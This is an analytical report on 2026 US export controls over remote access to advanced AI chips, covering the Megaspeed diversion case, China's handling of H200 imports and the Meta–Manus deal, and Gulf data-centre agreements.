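The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, though the public may comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

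The rule's main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a company to get a licence to export or re-export an advanced AI chip or server, or to transfer one within a foreign country, if the company knows that the item is going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the summed TPP of the chips concerned. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, most importantly China. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

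The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, a Chinese company may still rent a chip in Tennessee under this rule, because the chip has never left the country. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

In American export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Nvidia and the server makers therefore have to do much of the inspecting themselves.

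They may also have to check who the customer's own clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. The rule would therefore cover a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, to build a model for a client in Shanghai.

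The rule determines a customer's nationality by where the customer and its ultimate parent have their head offices. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore counts as Chinese, but a Malaysian company with a Chinese minority shareholder does not. The Affiliates Rule that threatened Nexperia is based on ownership instead.

A Chinese founder could, however, move his company's head office to Singapore and hold the shares himself, which would arguably make the company at the top of the chain Singaporean. BIS seems to have expected this, since it also makes sellers ask about ownership and control to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". It is less clear whether Chinese ownership alone triggers the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering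 companies that people or firms in China own or control, which is broader than the headquarters test in the rule's own summary.

The rule counts a customer's chips across "linked data centers", whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the chips between them. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta from a linked network, it has 12.7 million TPP and exceeds the limit, though neither site does so alone. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't make clear what happens if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each.

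A supplier that reports the arrangement to BIS needs no licence for computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content. Online shops and social media companies use such systems, so this could exempt much of the computing ByteDance rents. But the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which they are doing.

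### What 12 million TPP amounts to

In calculating total processing performance (TPP), each multiply-accumulate step (a multiplication followed by an addition) counts as two operations. An H100 does about 494.75 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. A customer therefore exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, which fit in 95 eight-chip servers that together draw about one megawatt.

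The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series, does 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and 334 of them exceed the limit. National Law Review has worked out the figures for other hardware too:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

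The limit of 758 chips is small by the standards of the leading developers. Meta's Llama 3 cluster of 2024 was more than 21 times as large. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 on about 200,000 chips, more than 200 times the limit. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single customer order each year without a licence, although that rule counted chips shipped and the new limit counts chips accessed.

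It is not so small that nobody could train a good model below it. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but the same TPP. That cluster was 2.7 times over today's limit. Spread over 757 chips, however, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months instead of two. (This assumes that the smaller cluster works equally well, and it leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.)

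TPP measures speed, so the limit restricts how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while one that rents 1,000 for a week does not. As the rule is worded, a company could also rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models, because each copy can answer its users independently. The rule is therefore likely to hurt Chinese developers most when they want to train a near-frontier model quickly, and much less when they want to serve customers.

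### Chips already installed abroad

An export rule normally takes effect at the border, but many chips had already crossed it. BIS applies its rule to those chips through the term "transfer (in-country)", which American export regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A chip in Johor can therefore be "transferred" without being moved. If the operator starts renting out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the end use has changed, and whoever holds the chips needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them.

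Sellers must now warn their buyers of this. An operator also can't avoid the rule by having the chips built into a Taiwanese server, because the "de minimis" allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply once somebody in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

The argument is weaker for Chinese customers who were using a data centre before the rule, because their use of the chips has not changed. Section 744.24(b)(3) requires the operator of a data centre that already provides them with a "significant volume" of compute to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. An application still pending with BIS is not enough. The section doesn't define "significant", and WilmerHale notes that it does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), it is also unclear what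 happens to an operator that applies in time but receives no answer.

If existing services may continue until February, Chinese developers have an incentive to train models before then. Ninety days is longer than DeepSeek needed for the final training run of V3. After such a run, the customer has the weights and no longer needs that data centre.

BIS also now says that the 2023 restriction on sales already covered chips that went to a data centre for a Chinese company that is its exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total compute. On this view, some operators and their suppliers have been breaking the law for up to three years, and BIS wants them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deals contestable, understandably, since BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

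The same history casts doubt on BIS's authority for parts of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it express power over remote access to chips, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS can argue that it is regulating the chip, over which it has always claimed authority, and that a change of use already counted as a transfer. A court may not decide the question soon, because the export control statute exempts BIS from the usual procedure by which courts review federal agencies. The question may only come up when BIS tries to fine someone.

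### What BIS can do to an operator who refuses

If an operator in Johor keeps serving a Chinese customer after February without a licence, BIS can't send agents to pull out the chips. It can fine the operator up to twice the value of the transaction, and the Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison. These penalties do little to deter a company that has no assets in the United States and whose managers never travel there.

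The Entity List is the more serious threat because it restricts the operator's suppliers. A listing can stop updates and repairs as well as new chips. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes how Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, settled 66 alleged violations for $2 million in October 2026. Some of them arose because listed customers could still get its updates. Nvidia would have to cut off a listed operator, and within a few years the operator would have only old hardware to rent out.

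According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department will also watch for host states that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Such requirements now cover about 45 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, for which BIS presumes approval. National Law Review (2026) reports that for Indonesia and the other four, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. A Malaysian minister who wants more data centres therefore has a reason to help enforce the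 American chip controls.

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. Section 744.24 would still apply to Microsoft if it then rented 1,000 H100s there to Alibaba. The exemption may not last in this form. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent remarks by the president about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad.

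### Megaspeed

Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on its trade blacklist. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that American authorities accuse the company of diverting advanced AI chips to China. If the allegations are true, Megaspeed combined lawful renting with smuggling and used some of the same servers for both.

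Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) summarises the company's own filings. Megaspeed took its present name in 2023 and belongs to another Singapore company, Swiftdata. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Two Singapore citizens are the only officers of both companies. On paper, Megaspeed and its parent were both Singaporean, so the headquarters test that BIS had applied to sales since 2023 would not have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips.

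ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) relays the more serious claims, which unnamed people made to the Wall Street Journal. By their account, Megaspeed told Nvidia that Alibaba was an anchor customer and in November 2023 joined Nvidia's partner programme, which gave it priority access to new chips. It brought servers to Malaysia and rented computing to Alibaba, which was legal, but some of those servers allegedly later went to a company in Shanghai, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and in November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance.

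No court has found that Megaspeed diverted anything. American investigators began their inquiry in 2024 and inspected the company with Singapore officials in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The government can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a criminal court would require.

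Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that after months of work the ministry had not established that it had, and that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Singapore found no basis to prosecute Alice Huang, a former managing director.

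In a separate case, prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies. The latest charges concern the purchase of 917 servers allegedly linked to a fraud on the suppliers. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, although the Wall Street Journal's sources say one of the defendants took part in Megaspeed's major decisions.

### How much leaks, and what the rule may change

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely. Epoch AI's median estimate was that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled through 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and the think tank's figure is a count of chips, whatever their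 computing power.

Epoch's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records provides more direct evidence of smuggling because it uses what companies declared. But it misses servers that smugglers declared as something else, and some of the machines it counts may have contained no restricted chips. Criminal cases cover only a small part of the smuggling. If each of the 917 servers in the Singapore charges held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, or roughly one per cent of Epoch's median estimate.

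None of these methods measures renting. A chip in Johor that a Chinese company uses from Shanghai correctly appears in customs records as a Malaysian import. BIS may learn more about renting from the customer records that sellers must now collect than anyone has learned from trade statistics.

Supporters of the rule argue that a restriction on buying chips does little if the buyer can rent the same chips abroad. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the bill on remote access had some support from both parties in Congress. Supporters can also point to the Megaspeed allegations. A huge order for Johor with Alibaba behind it now gives reason for suspicion, which it hardly did while Chinese companies could lawfully fill a Malaysian data centre.

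However, ending legal rental abroad may make it more attractive to divert chips into China illegally. National Law Review questions why anyone would have diverted chips while renting seemed to be legal. People evidently did, but a company that loses its rented cluster in February has one more reason to do so. Washington would also lose leverage if Chinese companies replaced rented chips with diverted ones, because an operator in Johor depends on American supplies and can close a Chinese customer's account, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a server in Shanghai.

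How much this matters depends on what Chinese companies can use instead. Huawei still makes too few chips for most developers to replace a large rented cluster with Chinese ones soon. Developers could design their own chips and order them from a foundry abroad, but the same rule makes that harder because it leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not meant for a data centre.

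Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule misguided in January 2025, and it has an interest in selling chips to data centres whose capacity Chinese customers rent. It was in a poor position to fight the new rule because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

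Malaysia has moved towards the American position. It has required permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, and its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes fraud, so its cases depend on whether somebody lied to a supplier. A Singapore company that truthfully tells Dell it will rent its servers to Alibaba presumably breaks no Singapore law, even if it breaks American law.

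China can also put pressure on the operators. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out such American measures might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Wingtech's suit in Dongguan is based on that law, and a Chinese customer could try the same claim against an operator that closes its account on American orders. An operator in Johor with assets in China may therefore have to choose in February between risking being put on the Entity List and risking a lawsuit in a Chinese court.

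## China's decisions on the H200 chip and the sale of Manus

In 2026 China kept out most of the Nvidia chips that the United States had approved for sale to Chinese companies. It also made Meta give up Manus, an AI company whose founders had moved it from China to Singapore before selling it.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its performance below the American limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, roughly a seventh of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. The Trump administration blocked its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) criticises the reversal. The April decision cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in surplus stock and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library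 (2025).

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip in China in return for the new permission, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reports. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to a copy of its remarks on VectorShift.

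Such a regulation would have had no clear legal basis. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *United States Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, not with the cost of any service. A charge set as a share of revenue has the same defect. The export control statute of 2018 also bars the government from charging for licence applications. The administration could have called the payment voluntary, though Nvidia could hardly have refused it and still expected a licence.

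By late October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, so a 15 per cent share came to about $7.5 million. China was partly responsible for the low sales. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

### The terms for the H200

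In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began to decide them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describe the main conditions:

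- The exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive for use at home.
- The buyer must follow compliance procedures, including screening, and may not put the chips to military use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without the testing requirement the chips could go straight to China. Sending them through the United States first makes them imports, which the government may tax, and Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on them under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives the tariff as the reason for the route. The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the 15 per cent did. Someone could still argue that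 taxing chips which enter the country only to leave it again amounts to an export tax, but Nvidia had lobbied for the sales and had little reason to sue.

Licence decisions are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the export control statute to publish those for AI chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together, the approved chips have a total processing performance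 (TPP) of at least 13.9 billion, more than 17 times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let India or Poland import through 2027.

### China's own licence for the same chip

A Chinese buyer also needed permission from Beijing. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month it reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed another approval in March. But by mid-May Nvidia had still not delivered any. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten companies had American clearance by then, and that some had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

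The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, now decides on each H200 purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares this to the American procedure, which also limits quantities and dictates where the chips go. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

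Beijing also wants each company to keep most of its US-approved chips in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Hong Kong's data centres couldn't run them all. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips need about 750 megawatts, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* puts the total capacity of the city's 47 data centres at about 581 megawatts.

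China has not seized these chips, so their owners may keep them or, if American rules allow, sell them elsewhere, but they can't bring them to the customers for whom Nvidia made them. China has also given companies much of the policy as private guidance, which leaves them no published ban to challenge. Such guidance may still break world trade law. In 1988 a trade panel found that Japan had unlawfully restricted chip exports through informal guidance to its manufacturers. China could plead national security, and the United States would be in an awkward position to complain because it restricts the same chips on that ground.

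### How many chips have arrived

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he included Hong Kong. His statement is now out of date, because ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips over the summer, and several large internet companies had received about that many by November.

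On 17 November Nvidia announced $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. It also said that it had stopped shipping and planned no more shipments, without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost at least $15 billion at those prices, so Nvidia or its distributors probably still own most of them.

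There is no official count of deliveries. If five companies received 10,000 chips each, about 50,000 licensed chips have reached the mainland, less than 6 per cent of the number Washington had approved by May. Intermediaries have also brought in small quantities. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already brought in more than ten times the computing power of those 50,000 chips by the end of 2025.

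### The American argument over selling

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps developers there on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rewrite and retest much of it to use Huawei's, so they tend to keep buying from Nvidia. The company told investors in August 2025 that American AI technology could become "the world's standard", according to a transcript on AlphaStreet. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

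Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia for training. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

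But the H200 licences did little to create this dependence, because few chips arrived. Another weakness of the argument is that Beijing understands it too. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that his remarks had led Chinese officials to discourage purchases of the H20.

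Opponents say the sales strengthen a rival. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a congressional hearing in January that they would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former American official, objected that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

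They would have a strong case if China had let the chips in. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling imply that China had computing power equivalent to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. Measured by total processing performance, the 879,000 approved chips would have increased that by more than 40 per cent, whereas sales of 60,000 to 96,000 chips increase it by 3 to 5 per cent.

Still, FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) reasonably argues that small sales can matter, because a developer can put all of its chips into one training run. A cluster of 10,000 H200s could complete DeepSeek V3's final training run in under twelve days. Leading American developers use more than 100,000 chips at a time, so 10,000 H200s would help a Chinese company train a strong model but not catch up with them.

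### Why Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government worries that American chips may contain hidden weaknesses and that the supply may stop. Nvidia denies building in backdoors, and nobody has publicly shown one in an H20 or H200. Beijing still has some reason for concern, because each H200 passes through a laboratory in the United States, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. There is more evidence for the worry about supply. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and in November Nvidia stopped shipping chips for which it had licences.

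Huawei can't yet fill the gap. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that it could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited this figure to argue that Chinese demand was unlikely to shift to domestic makers if Washington blocked H20 sales. A figure of about 750,000 chips for 2026 comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. According to the transcript, Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, was allotted 16,000, and expected the shortage to last about three years.

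If those numbers are roughly right, keeping out the H200 does not raise Huawei's output this year, since Huawei can already sell everything it makes. China would benefit later, because developers who have to run their models on Ascend chips will adapt their software to them, and Huawei can count on customers when it expands its factories. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories have fewer chips than they could have had. The policy of using Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference limits the harm, because Chinese chips have done worst at training.

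After meeting Xi Jinping on 19 November, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### Meta buys Manus, and China reverses the sale

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. A few months after launching Manus in March 2025, the developer became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus ran largely on models that other companies had trained, so a buyer would mainly get the agent software, the users and the team.

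Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China opened an investigation almost at once, and in March 2026 barred two of the three founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* (2026) reports that the order resulted from a security review of foreign investment, and that Beijing also accused the parties of breaking its rules on technology exports. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

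By June Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data and told its own staff to stop using the product. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reports that the founders were seeking about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back. Meta had already paid early investors, including Tencent, which made the payments harder to undo. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete the data that certain users had generated since the purchase. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal.

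### What Beijing claimed authority over

Chinese law provides several grounds for such an order. Under rules in force since January 2021, the government can review direct or indirect foreign investments in China that give the investor control of a business in important technologies. If the deal is already complete, the government can order the investor to sell and to restore the earlier situation. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, which leaves little room for an appeal.

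China's rules on technology exports apply when someone transfers technology out of the country through a sale, an investment, a licence or technical services. Exporting technology on a restricted list requires a permit. In 2020 China added software that recommends content to individual users to that list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. China's Export Control Law of the same year also applies when Chinese citizens supply controlled technology to foreigners.

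Investment reviews normally concern businesses in the reviewing country. In 2019 the United States made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell Grindr, a California dating app it had bought years earlier. Manus, however, had its headquarters and core team in Singapore when Meta bought it. China seems to have based its claim on where the technology came from. Engineers had developed it in Beijing and Wuhan, so the company's move to Singapore could count as an export that needed permission, and the sale to Meta as a second step in the same transfer.

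The United States makes a similar claim through the foreign direct product rule, but that rule sets out tests that a manufacturer can check in advance. Beijing treated Manus as Chinese, although the company would probably have counted as Singaporean under the headquarters test that BIS applies to customers of foreign data centres.

China could enforce its claim without Singapore's help because Manus's founders are Chinese citizens and were in China when the government barred them from leaving. Meta also had revenue at risk, since advertisers based in China brought it more than $18 billion in 2024.

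Meta's engineers had months to learn how Manus worked, and the order could not recover that knowledge, even with user data deleted. Manus also did not move back to China. A Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to start the business abroad, before there is any technology in China for Beijing to claim.

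## American chips in Gulf data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy, open land and large state funds, but neither can make AI chips. American developers can get the chips but struggle to find enough electricity at home. China turned away most of the chips that Washington had approved, whereas the two Gulf states want as many as they can get. The bargaining since 2025 has therefore been about how many chips the Gulf states get, on what conditions, and what the United States receives in return.

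### The agreements of 2025

During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in the UAE. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

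The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, has a planned capacity of one gigawatt. G42 is to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. A rack of 72 GB300s, Nvidia's system built around the B300 chip, draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could run about half a million chips and the whole campus about 2.5 million.

Saudi Arabia made its own deal with Nvidia that week. Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 chips for Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund had just set up. Computer Weekly described this as the first stage of a five-year plan for several hundred thousand chips, which would draw 500 megawatts.

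The deals still required export licences, which the Commerce Department granted in November 2025. It allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) gives the same figure. Each company's allotment needs only about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of Stargate UAE's capacity. But its total processing performance (TPP), about 1.9 billion, is more than twice what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed either country through 2027.

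The department attached security and reporting conditions to the licences but did not publish them in detail. An earlier deal gives some idea of what Washington wants. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had promised to remove Huawei's equipment, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

### The July 2026 rule

The war with Iran helped the UAE get easier access to American chips. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes in support of the American side and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati officials then asked the White House again for easier access to chips. BIS granted it in July, and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment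 for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the UAE's part in the war among the reasons.

BIS moved the UAE out of the country groups it watches for missile technology and chemical and biological weapons, and into the group for close export-control partners. That move alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement anyway and exempted a list of buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
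- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Every end user of a shipment must be on the list. Other companies can apply to join it, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Legal 500 reports that under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes it will approve licences for other buyers in the UAE. Companies on the list must still follow that rule's limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

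G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status, but BIS has not defined the term. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. The term could mean incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake to Americans, or a separate American board for the sensitive parts of the business. Hindustan Times cites people who say G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure.

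If G42 misses the deadline, it will need licences, but BIS now presumes approval for the UAE, so while that policy lasts G42 may face delays more than a loss of chips. Becoming American would change more for G42, because Washington already claims authority over the chips based on their origin and would gain authority over the company that builds the campus based on its nationality. G42 would also find it harder to sell "sovereign AI", its offer of computing power to governments that want to keep their data out of reach of American law.

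Saudi Arabia has no status comparable to the UAE's, and Humain depends on a licence that BIS can revoke. Park suggests that defence ties explain part of the difference, since the UAE and India are the only Major Defense Partners of the United States. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, and it is unclear whether Humain's compliance gets similar supervision. Chinese connections explain less of the difference, since both countries have them. Huawei's cloud service has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

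### What the two countries have built

Construction is well behind the announcements. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, and in late October EnterpriseAM still described the project as under construction. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the full campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware cites in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned.

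Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. In October 2026 it signed its first foreign anchor customer, the cloud company Nebius, for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon (EnterpriseAM's *Humain finds its anchor*). The state oil company Aramco has since completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain and will run Humain's services across its own operations (EnterpriseAM's *Offset growth*). The deal gives Humain money and a large domestic customer. The Saudi government's target is far higher than Humain's, at more than 14 gigawatts (Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026).

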